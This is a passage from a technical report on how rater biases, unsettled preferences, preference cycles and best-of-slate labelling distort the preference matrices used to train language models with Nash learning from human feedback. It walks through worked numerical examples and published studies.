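Balancing the order also fails when the order bias differs between responses. Suppose raters would prefer a long answer to a short one 48% of the time if order had no effect. Coming first adds eight points to the long answer's chance but only two to the short answer's, because raters tire before reaching the short answer when the long one comes first. The long answer then wins 56% of the time when first and 46% when second, which averages to 51%. With τ = 0.008 and a reference policy that treats the two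 equally, this error raises the long answer's share of the model's output from 8% to 78%.

Randomising the order of responses does not remove a general preference for longer ones, and there are signs that raters have one. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings of AI responses in PRISM, a public dataset. Length, formatting and refusal language predicted ratings at least as well as text measures of the qualities that people had said mattered to them. Some of the effect reflects real taste, since people who asked for shorter answers in written feedback also gave length less weight in their ratings. Randomising the order cannot separate that taste from a habit of mistaking length for thoroughness.

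### The wording of the question and the missing context

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in a question can change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) gives the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. In an experiment it describes, annotators marked tweets as hate speech or offensive language. They found 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions shared a screen, but 33.8% with one ordering of the two questions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested wording in choices between pairs of paths rather than texts. It replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with questions meant to steer people towards a particular way of judging. Other experiments in the paper trained people or showed them extra information. Wu cites this work as evidence that simple changes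 in wording or display shift raters' choices.

A wording effect leaves the preference matrix antisymmetric, and swapping the order of the responses does not remove it. If all raters saw the same instructions, the effect cannot be detected from the labels, and the model learns the equilibrium for whatever question raters thought they were answering. Raters who are each perfectly consistent may still be answering different questions, since one may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

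Missing context causes a similar problem. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that further information could reverse the judgement in many and perhaps most comparisons. The better answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. When the prompt omits this, raters have to guess, and the preference probability averages over their guesses. The researchers built a synthetic dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which every preference reverses under some alternative context. One example is a prompt for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, where the better essay depends on whether the reader wants nutritional facts or economics.

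Pitis and colleagues propose stating the context and collecting preferences given that context. In NLHF this means adding the context to the prompt, which gives each context its own preference matrix and its own equilibrium. They prove, for reward models, that the total error is at most the error in predicting preferences within a context plus the error from inferring the wrong context. The second error remains when the model is in use, because users often leave out the context too.

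### Earlier items and displayed suggestions

Raters judge many items in a row and can end up measuring each one against the last. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that after several highly subjective texts, they scored the next ones as less subjective than they otherwise might have. The paper cites similar sequence effects in earlier studies of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech. All of this evidence comes from raters judging one text at a time.

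A pairwise choice should be less vulnerable to this kind of anchoring. If a brilliant answer makes the next two look worse by the same amount, the choice between them does not change. But earlier items can still change what the rater looks for. Someone who has just read five rambling answers may value brevity more in the next comparison, which favours the shorter response whichever is shown first. Giving each rater a different random sequence stops any one pair from always following the same item, but the measured preference probability still depends on the kinds of items in the batch.

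Some labelling tools anchor annotators more directly by showing them a model's proposed label to accept or correct. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that two groups of annotators accepted 68% to 73% of suggestions, with almost no change between rounds. It concludes that annotators with good suggestions stay critical and label more consistently. A steady acceptance rate is weak evidence that annotators stay critical, because those who always deferred would also have one. Shared suggestions can also make annotators agree on a mistake.

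Even modest deference to suggestions could seriously distort a preference matrix. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time but defer on a fifth of occasions to a suggestion that always names B, A's measured win rate falls to 48%. In the three-response cycle with margins of 0.10, that would make the unregularised model answer B every time. Randomising the order of the responses does not correct this, so it is safer to hide suggestions until the rater has chosen.

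### Answers without a settled preference

These effects all distort a preference that the rater is assumed to have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost random answers when a survey repeated a political question months later. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Constructed preferences, by contrast, are judgements that people form while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

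Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets. In PRISM, people talked with language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used a sentence-embedding model, which turns text into numerical vectors, to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of a person's score shifts. In PRISM, 136 of 683 candidate pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

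Both figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. The PluriHarms observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought the prompts in four of those pairs deserved different ratings. About 106 of the 240 inconsistent observations differed in the direction the researchers expected, going by the appendix's definitions, which fit the totals better than the main text's. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical responses.

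A robustness check in the appendix gives a much higher PRISM rate, about 55% across 43,933 pairs. Chen and colleagues count 7,978 PRISM conversations with an average of 3.7 rated answers to the opening prompt, which yields about 40,000 pairs of different answers to the same prompt. The check may therefore mostly count cases where people rated different answers differently. The same could be true of the paper's claim that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs.

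The cleanest evidence is 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave different ratings to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The ratings differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers sorted the cases by suspected cause.

| Classification | Cases | Example and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
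| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a claim about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 |

These percentages do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the sample excludes everyone who gave similar ratings both times. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that their classification is an interpretation. They leaned towards calling a case a non-attitude if nobody could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content. Given that criterion, it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks.

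Seven pairs of prompts in PluriHarms allow a test of framing. Three pairs made the same request in different words, and for these pairs the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 observations. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. For the other four pairs, annotators rated the supposedly milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of 392 observations. For a preference matrix, changes in individual ratings that cancel out across people matter less than a shift in the average. Wording clearly shifted the average in one of the three reworded pairs. The average moved by 14.9 points between the two reactor prompts, by 1.1 for a pair about reverse-engineering software, and not at all for a pair about Goldman Sachs executives.

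Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that drew five annotators at a time. The verdict flipped for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The appendix does not connect these counts to the 18.6%. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average.

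The measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, rather than retesting the person on the same prompts. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme can score as inconsistent, while someone who rates them all near 100 scores as consistent. Filtering out inconsistent raters might therefore remove some of the most discerning ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model.

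They argue against relying on a richer statistical model to absorb the noise, because an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on framing, and because the less consistent annotators lean towards leniency instead of scattering evenly. They reject carelessness as the explanation because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording. They also argue that the errors will not average out at scale because they are systematic.

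They concede more on other points. They accept that comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response probably work well, and that full testing is expensive, though they think small checks are affordable. They also accept that human feedback may become less central to training, but note that developers still use it for safety and personalisation. They regard it as an open question how common the problem is and how much it harms trained models.

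The objection most relevant to NLHF is that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a developer can reasonably train on. Ghafouri and colleagues agree when the person's answers vary because they weigh legitimate considerations differently, but not when they have no view or are influenced by irrelevant wording. NLHF is well suited to the first case because it takes probabilities as its input, but it has no means of detecting the other two.

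### From inconsistent ratings to pairwise choices

A rater's scores can change without changing which response they prefer. Someone who rates two responses 87 and 60 one day, and 54 and 30 the next, still prefers the first. In PRISM, the median gap between the highest and lowest ratings for the same prompt was 52 points, so a 15-point shift would often leave the order intact. Labels on a simpler scale can also be fairly stable. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, two annotators labelled 80 hidden repeats. One kept the original label on 61 of them and the other on 67.

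In Wu's experiment, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of these choices, the next page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and one praised the accuracy of a response they had just turned down. This shows that written justifications are a poor test of whether a rater had a preference. Because the swap came after the choice, the experiment does not show that the original choices were random or that people would have chosen differently a second time. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, but that measures disagreement between people, which NLHF can represent.

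If a share w of answers is random on every pair, each margin shrinks by that share, but the majorities stay the same, as they do under balanced position bias. Wu observed something similar when training reward models on deliberately corrupted labels. Swapping a random 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, while the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank steadily as more labels were swapped. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did far more damage than swapping the 30% with the widest gaps. NLHF should show the same pattern, since an error can reverse a majority when the preference probability is near one half.

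A "no preference" option lets raters say when they are indifferent. *Aligning Model Evaluations with Human Preferences* (2024) offered "About the Same", though evaluators could also choose it when neither response satisfied them. The developer can count each such answer as half a win for each response, which gives the same result on average as indifferent raters choosing at random, but with less noise. Discarding these answers gives a different preference matrix. If 30 raters prefer A, 20 prefer B and 50 have no preference, P(A ≻ B) is 0.55 with half-wins and 0.60 with the 50 discarded. In a three-response cycle where each response beats the next with probability 0.55, discarding them for A and B alone would raise the third response's share of the Nash equilibrium from a third to a half.

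Raters may not use the "no preference" option as intended. In *PARIKSHA*, people picked a winner in 53% of comparisons where they had marked both responses as containing made-up content. They may have sensibly chosen the less bad response, or they may have been reluctant to declare a tie. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) notes that annotators tend to learn which labels trigger follow-up questions and may avoid those labels, so choosing "no preference" should not require an explanation if the other options don't.

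Repeated items can show how much of the data is random. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. Repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each would cost $250. Some of the repeats should swap the two responses, because a rater who always picks the first one will look perfectly consistent if the order stays the same. The recommended minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person is too small for judging individuals. A rater whose true agreement rate is 80% could easily score from 62% to 98% on 20 repeats, so the results are more useful for estimating the reliability of the whole pool than for deciding whom to exclude.

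## Whether preference cycles are real or produced by the judging

The usual argument for replacing a reward with a game is that preferences can contain cycles, which no reward can represent. Koriyama and Liang (2026) make this argument in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, ties aside, if the majority preferences contain no cycle, some reward ranks every pair of responses as the majority does. RLHF may still fit a different reward, as in the colour example.

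However, a measured cycle may not reflect what anyone values. It can come from disagreement between people who are each consistent, or from individuals whose own choices are cyclic. The labelling tool or a shortage of labels can also create one.

### Four ways to produce the same matrix

The three-rater cycle of Munos and colleagues comes from disagreement between consistent raters, a pattern that Condorcet described in 1785. A cycle can also form when all raters agree. Suppose responses A, B and C score 1, 2 and 3 for accuracy and 3, 2 and 1 for brevity. Every rater picks the more accurate response if they notice a gap in accuracy, which takes at least two points, and otherwise picks the briefer one. They pick A over B and B over C because they don't notice a one-point gap, but they pick C over A. Each response has a total score of 4, so a rater who added up the scores would call it a three-way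 tie. Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) describes an employer with a similar rule, who treats candidates with similar IQ scores as equally bright and hires the more experienced one.

The table shows how all four sources can give the same three win rates of 2/3.

| Source | How each win rate comes to 2/3 | What raters actually prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Three equal groups rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB | Each group has its own favourite |
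| Intransitive individuals | Everyone follows the accuracy rule but clicks the wrong response a third of the time | Nobody has a stable favourite |
| Labelling tool | A always appears before B, B before C and C before A, and the first response wins two thirds of the time | All three equally |
| Few labels | Each pair gets three labels, which happen to split two to one | All three equally |

Without a penalty, NLHF learns the same policy in every row, which gives each response a probability of one third, because the equilibrium depends on the margins and not on what caused them. Liu and colleagues describe such mixtures as preserving minority preferences, but that is true only in the first of these four cases.

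In the second row, the mixture seems undesirable. The model gives its least accurate answer a third of the time because raters overlook small differences in accuracy. If they noticed every difference and gave accuracy twice the weight of brevity, C would beat both other answers and the model would always choose it. Raters can also disagree without producing a mixture. If 51% prefer A and 49% prefer B, and there is no third response, the unregularised model always answers A.

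### Cycles from near-ties

Cycles often appear in majority labels even when raters have no overall preference. Suppose raters are evenly split on each pair drawn from three responses, and a developer takes the majority of an odd number of labels for each pair, using separate raters for each. Each majority is equally likely to go either way, so there are eight equally likely patterns. Six of them fit a ranking, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction, so a quarter of such triples look cyclic.

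Collecting more labels reduces false cycles only if raters have a real preference between the responses. Suppose they prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 60% of the time. If the majority label for each pair matches the true preference with probability q, the probability of a cycle is q(1 − q).

| Labels per pair | Cycles if all pairs are tied | Cycles if each true win rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
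| 1 | 25% | 24% |
| 25 | 25% | 13% |
| 101 | 25% | 2% |

With one label per pair, the number of cycles is almost no evidence of whether raters have an order of preference. With more labels, a false cycle between tied responses has smaller margins, but the unregularised equilibrium depends only on the ratios between the margins. A cycle with margins of 0.1 percentage points therefore gives the same mixture as one with margins of 10 points. A penalty for leaving the reference policy helps, because it keeps the policy close to the reference when margins are small compared with the penalty's weight, τ.

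### The dispute over intransitive people

Tversky designed his experiments to provoke cycles and made no claim about how common they are in general. He offered people pairs of gambles from a set of five, ranging in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made neighbouring chances hard to tell apart. He expected people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

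Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair. Six participants' majority choices contained a cycle, and a statistical test rejected consistent majorities for five of them. One participant picked the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbours, but picked the smallest prize over the largest 85% of the time. In an interview afterwards, another described the threshold rule almost exactly but still doubted that it could lead to a cycle.

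The cycles depended on the spacing of the options. In a test with 36 other students, 13 showed the predicted pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances of winning. In another experiment, which is closer to judging a model's responses, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Among the 15 students he selected, 31% of triples were cyclic, compared with the 20% he would have expected from consistent majorities.

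Tversky also argued that the way options are displayed affects how people choose. People who compare options attribute by attribute can produce cycles, unless differences on every attribute count in a very regular way, but people who form an overall impression of each option and compare those impressions cannot. He thought people were more likely to form overall impressions when they saw the options one at a time. By this reasoning, showing raters two responses side by side should produce more cycles than having them score each response separately.

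Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a cycle in one person's majority choices is as ambiguous as a cycle in a group's. They imagine an academic who always meets a student at the venue nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches equally often in three buildings, and the venues rank ABC from the first, BCA from the second and CAB from the third, from nearest to farthest. She therefore picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, although she always follows the same sensible rule.

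Their own test lets a person's ranking change between choices but requires every choice to come from some ranking. Any ranking of three options agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Averaging over rankings therefore gives

1 ≤ P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2,

which is the form that *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* uses. With up to five options, the converse also holds: if every triple satisfies these limits, the choices could have come from changing rankings. The academic's win rates sum to exactly 2. Raters who followed the accuracy rule without error would reach 3. The test can also fail someone whose majorities are consistent. A person who picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but C over A 30% of the time, has a sum of 2.1.

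This test removes most of Tversky's evidence for intransitive individuals. Six of his eight participants exceeded at least one limit, but only one by a statistically significant amount. Even the participant who picked the smallest prize over the largest 85% of the time passed. A ranking can agree with at most four of the five links in a cycle of five gambles, so the five win rates can sum to at most 4. This participant's rates summed to 4.10, which is only about half a standard error above the limit with 20 choices per pair.

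Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated versions of Tversky's gambles and two new sets of gambles. This produced 54 sets of choices, with 20 choices for every pair. Two of the 54 exceeded the limits significantly, both from the same student. Chance alone could produce two or three at the 5% level. The test was reasonably sensitive, detecting 77% of 1,000 simulated cases that broke the limits.

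Their data also show why counting cycles is misleading. Each set contained 200 triples of choices, of which about 50 would be cyclic if a student flipped a coin for every choice. The two sets that failed the test had 29 and 46 cyclic triples, but twelve sets that passed had more than 29, and one of those had 55.

Passing the test does not prove that people are transitive, and Regenwetter and colleagues concede that some mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data. Suppose a share s of raters follow the accuracy rule without error, and the rest are evenly split on every pair. Each win rate is then 1/2 + s/2, and the sum stays within the limit if s is at most a third. Pooled labels could therefore hide a substantial minority of intransitive raters.

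Researchers still disagree about whether preference cycles are real. *Risky decision making* reports that later studies failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many individuals' majority choices were inconsistent in predictable ways. Changing rankings can also produce inconsistent majorities, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* cites experiments by Butler and Pogrebna, who concluded that the cycles they observed reflected intransitive preferences rather than noise. Carefully chosen options can probably make some people choose in cycles, but there is little sign that they often do so without such options. Most of this evidence comes from choices between gambles, and people may compare long texts quite differently.

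### The theorem that cycles are nearly certain

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are almost unavoidable once there are enough responses. With at least three raters and n responses, they prove that the probability of at least one cycle is no lower than

1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A cycle somewhere among the responses doesn't by itself make the model mix its answers. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time and takes all the weight. They therefore prove a second result, that the probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as n grows. It falls roughly as 1/√n with three raters and as 1/n with any even number of them.

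Both results assume that each rater independently draws a strict ranking of all n responses, with every possible ranking equally likely, which social choice theorists call impartial culture. Half of all possible rankings put any given response above any other, so every preference probability in the population of raters is exactly one half. Every policy is therefore an equilibrium of the unregularised game. The population's preference matrix has no cycles, and they appear only in the votes of a finite panel.

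The cycles are genuine disagreement if only the three panel members' opinions matter. But raters normally stand in for a much larger public, and in that case the cycles are sampling noise of the kind that ties produce. Liu and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing to subjective questions, where opinions may vary almost uniformly. That seems plausible for a question about favourite colours, but much less so when some responses are false or badly written, because most raters will rank those low.

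Cycles also become more likely as the number of responses grows. With three raters under impartial culture, a given triple of responses has a 1/18 probability of being cyclic, and triples that share no responses are independent. A cycle is therefore more likely than not with 39 responses, which form 13 separate triples, and the probability exceeds 95% with 159 responses. In another case, the proof in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gives an upper bound on the probability of no cycle that is multiplied by 2303/2304 for every four responses. The bound guarantees a 50% chance of a cycle only at about 6,400 responses, though the true probability is presumably much higher.

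Liu and colleagues cite a formula from Blin (1973) for the probability of a cycle with an unlimited number of raters. It treats the majorities on different pairs as independent, which gives a 25% chance of a cycle among three responses. This is correct when separate raters judge each pair, as in the example with eight patterns, but too high when each rater ranks all three responses. Someone who ranks A above B has a two-thirds chance of also ranking A above C, so the majorities remain correlated however many raters there are, and the probability of a cycle is about 8.8%. Collecting pairs from separate people therefore produces nearly three times as many false cycles as collecting full rankings when raters have no shared preferences.

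Liu and colleagues also simulated whole populations, choosing at random what share of people held each of the six possible rankings. About 6% of these populations had a cycle. The cycles exist in the populations themselves rather than arising from a small panel, so this simulation is more informative about real disagreement. But the 6% figure depends on the assumption that every division of opinion is equally likely.

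### Finding the source of a cycle in human labels

Measuring how often people's judgments of model responses form cycles would answer much of this question, but common ways of collecting labels hide cycles in an individual rater's preferences. A rater who ranks four responses cannot produce a cycle, because the developer extracts all six pairs from that one ranking. Neither can a rater who scores each response separately. Cycles can still appear when the developer pools these labels across raters.

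Even a very large dataset can be uninformative for this reason. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compiles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. At least 95% of them come from an earlier dataset built from Reddit and Stack Exchange. That dataset counts a comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and has a higher score. Because the preferred comment always has the higher score, these labels can never form a cycle within a thread. The paper tests transitivity in language models acting as judges, not in people.

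Studies of models' own choices have found cycles from two of the sources described above. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces some cycles to a mix of several consistent orderings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds that models with a strong position bias are more likely to show cycles.

Better statistical tests for cycles in human labels are becoming available. The classical Kendall–Smith test compares the number of cyclic triples with the number expected from random choices. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, propose tests that account for the strength of each preference, and report that these detect cyclical preferences considerably better when the number of items is fixed. They also extend the tests to data where raters compared only a small fraction of the pairs, as is usual with model responses.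 In real datasets, they found substantial intransitivity that earlier analyses had missed. A positive result shows that no set of scores fits the data, but the cause could still be disagreement between raters, intransitivity within individual raters, or the labelling tool.

Telling these causes apart requires a suitable study design as well as a statistical test. If the three win rates around a cycle average more than two thirds, by more than sampling error can explain, disagreement between consistent raters cannot be the whole cause. If the average is below two thirds, as it is for every cycle with margins of 0.10, such disagreement could explain the whole cycle. A developer who suspects individual intransitivity needs the same people to judge all three pairs many times, with other items in between. Regenwetter and colleagues also recommend letting people say that they are indifferent, because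 forced choices between nearly equal options produce false cycles. To check the labelling tool, the developer can reverse the order of the responses in each pair. If the cycle also reverses, the tool created it.

How much a cycle matters depends on its size. Koriyama and Liang measure how far pairwise preferences depart from the closest set of scores, and show that the Nash policy approaches a reward-trained one as this departure shrinks to zero. Their game sets the penalty strength to 1, so margins in NLHF must be divided by its penalty strength, τ, before the result applies. With τ = 0.008, as in Munos and colleagues, the cyclic part of the preferences would have to be well under one percentage point for the two policies to be close. Detecting a margin of one percentage point at two standard errors requires about 10,000 labels for a single pair of responses.

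## Judgements that depend on the other responses shown

Showing raters several responses at once yields more labels than showing pairs, but the extra labels are sound only if the other responses shown do not affect each comparison. Discussions of this assumption are hard to follow because researchers use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" to name several different conditions.

### Three conditions with one name

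Luce's condition, from his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B to stay the same whatever other responses are shown. If people choose A twice as often as B when they see only those two, they must still do so when C is added, so C has to reduce both probabilities by the same proportion. This is possible only if each response has a fixed weight and people choose it in proportion to that weight. For pairs, that is the Bradley-Terry formula. NLHF drops this formula, so it does not need Luce's condition.

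A second condition, called slate independence here, is that a rater's verdict on A against B must not depend on which other responses are visible. NLHF does need this condition whenever the labels come from slates, because the matrix has only one cell for each pair. If the verdict varies with the slate, the cell holds an average over the slates that the developer happened to show.

Arrow's condition applies to the voting rule, not the raters. As Maura-Rivero and colleagues state it, the rule's choice between A and B may depend only on how each person ranks those two. Reward-based training violates this condition even when the raters' preferences don't change. In the colour experiment with five simulated people, the reward-trained model answered "red", but in a second run without green it answered "blue", although nobody's ranking of red and blue had changed. The model trained by self-play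 answered "blue" both times.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude from these runs that maximal-lottery methods satisfy the condition, but the test is easy because blue is the Condorcet winner in both. Suppose instead that A and B are the only responses and A beats B, so the unregularised equilibrium always gives A. If we add a response C that beats A and loses to B, and all three margins are equal, A's share falls from 1 to a third and B's rises from 0 to a third, even though nobody's view of A and B has changed. A weaker, probabilistic version of the condition does hold, in which the comparison between two policies that use only A and B depends only on P(A ≻ B).

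### Choosing the best response from a slate

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *RLHF and IIA*, that reward training can go wrong when raters pick their favourite from a set of responses. They note that such data can arise in ordinary use, as when a model suggests several replies to a customer service agent and the agent's choice is then used as training feedback.

The simplest example is a model that guesses people's favourite pet. Half of the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half of the choices. If the slate also includes "feline", a reward model that scores all three words equally predicts a third of the choices for each. But "feline" is just a second word for cat. If the cat lovers choose between their two words at random, "dog" keeps its half and "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each. The ratio of "dog" to "cat" changes from 1:1 to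 2:1, which breaks Luce's condition. Slate independence still holds, because every dog lover still prefers "dog" to "cat" and every cat lover still prefers "cat" to "dog".

Xu and colleagues generalise this in what they call a dichotomy model, which has two types of people and two categories of response. Each person likes every response in one category equally, sees no value in the other, and picks at random among the liked responses on the slate. In their simulation, 60% of people preferred the first category, and the starting model produced responses from it 80% of the time. Reward training taught the language model to produce the first category when raters chose from pairs, but the second when they chose from larger slates. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model, failed in the same way.

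The failure happens because members of the majority split their choices among several responses they like, while members of the minority concentrate theirs on the one or two that suit them. A reward model that assumes Luce's condition interprets this as strong support for the minority's responses. Xu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and slates of k ≥ 3 responses, training ends up entirely on the wrong category if the majority's share of the population is below

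(ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ),

where ζ is the share of sampled responses that belong to the majority's category. For k = 2 the expression equals one half, so pairs are safe. For k = 3 it simplifies to (1 + ζ)/3, which at ζ = 0.8 is exactly the 60% of the simulation. With slates of four it is about 66%, and it approaches 80% as slates grow. A starting model that already gives most people what they want therefore makes the failure more likely.

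The paper also includes an experiment with generated text. The only prompt it reports is a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. There were two training sets of 800 queries each. In the first, each query had one response from each model, and in the second, each had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both sets.

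Xu and colleagues then trained a reward model on each set, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs picked the preferred response about 70% of the time, roughly what always favouring GPT-4 would achieve. The model trained on slates of four was right less than 50% of the time, because it tended to give GPT-3.5 the higher score.

The paper's arithmetic for this reversal is confusing. In its example, an annotator picks a concise response over a single informative one 2/5 of the time. According to the paper, this would rise to 2/3 under Luce's condition if the slate had three informative responses, but it would actually fall to 2/11. The 2/3 figure applies if the annotator still picks the concise response 2/5 of the time from the slate of four. Each informative response then gets 1/5 of the choices, half as many as the concise one,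 so a reward model fitted to those choices would give the concise response a 2/3 chance of being preferred in a pair.

All of this concerns reward models and simulated choices, so it shows how the fitting can fail and not how people choose.

### Best-of-slate labels in the preference game

NLHF has no reward model, but whether it avoids the problem depends on how the developer turns choices into pairs. The calculation below is this report's own and uses the dichotomy model of Xu and colleagues.

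Suppose 60% of raters love cats and 40% love dogs, and each picks the best of "dog", "cat" and "feline". The choices come out as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The developer records that the chosen response beat each of the others. "Dog" then beats "cat" in 40% of the slates, "cat" beats "dog" in 30%, and the remaining 30% yield no label for that pair. The measured preference probability is

P(dog ≻ cat) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3) ≈ 0.57,

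although the true value is 0.40. The comparison of "dog" with "feline" gives the same figure. "Dog" is therefore the Condorcet winner of the measured matrix, and the unregularised equilibrium always answers "dog", against the wishes of 60% of raters. A penalty of τ = 0.008 hardly helps. With equal reference probabilities for the three words, "dog" still gets over 99.9% of the answers.

The error comes from missing labels. Half of the cat lovers drop out of the comparison between "dog" and "cat" because they clicked "feline", while no dog lover drops out. More synonyms make the error worse. If a share p of raters love cats and the slate has n words for a cat, "dog" wins the measured comparison whenever p is below n/(n + 1).

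| Raters who love cats | Measured P(dog ≻ cat), one word for cat | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The middle row with three words corresponds to the Oppenheimer experiment. If the simulated annotators were indifferent among the three GPT-4 responses, NLHF trained on these labels would also have favoured the GPT-3.5 response.

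Xu and colleagues suggest that converting a choice from a slate into several pairs could be a more robust heuristic, but warn that it may have other flaws. The conversion does not help in this example. A reward model fitted directly to the slate choices gives "dog" a score ln(4/3) higher than "cat", which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.57, the same as the converted pairs give. Treating the chosen response as beating each unchosen one recovers the true pairwise probabilities only if any two responses are chosen in the same ratio from the slate as from a pair, which is Luce's condition. A developer who adopts NLHF to avoid the Bradley-Terry formula can therefore reintroduce the same assumption when converting slate choices into pairs.

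Under the same model of raters, showing people only two responses at a time avoids the error, because 60% of those shown "dog" and "cat" choose "cat". Full rankings also avoid it. They give a label for every pair, and every cat lover ranks both "cat" and "feline" above "dog", so the estimate of P(dog ≻ cat) is 0.40. If the developer has only the best-of-slate choices, merging "cat" and "feline" into one response before counting also gives the right answer, but the developer must know which responses raters treat as equivalent.

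Best-of-slate choices are still informative. Halpern and colleagues cite a result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that, in a model with hidden utilities and under suitable structural conditions, choices of the best of three are enough to recover essentially the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could use these choices to estimate what kinds of raters there are, then calculate the preference matrix from that estimate. This would replace Luce's condition with other assumptions about raters, which would also need checking.

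### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Later work has mostly studied a related problem in which the pairwise labels are accurate but the set of responses is lopsided. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that under standard reward training, adding a near-copy of an existing response can substantially change the learned scores. They illustrate this with descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o mini both to write the descriptions and to play three types of annotator who care to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance got the highest average score with the original data, but descriptions about art did once the researchers added near-copies.

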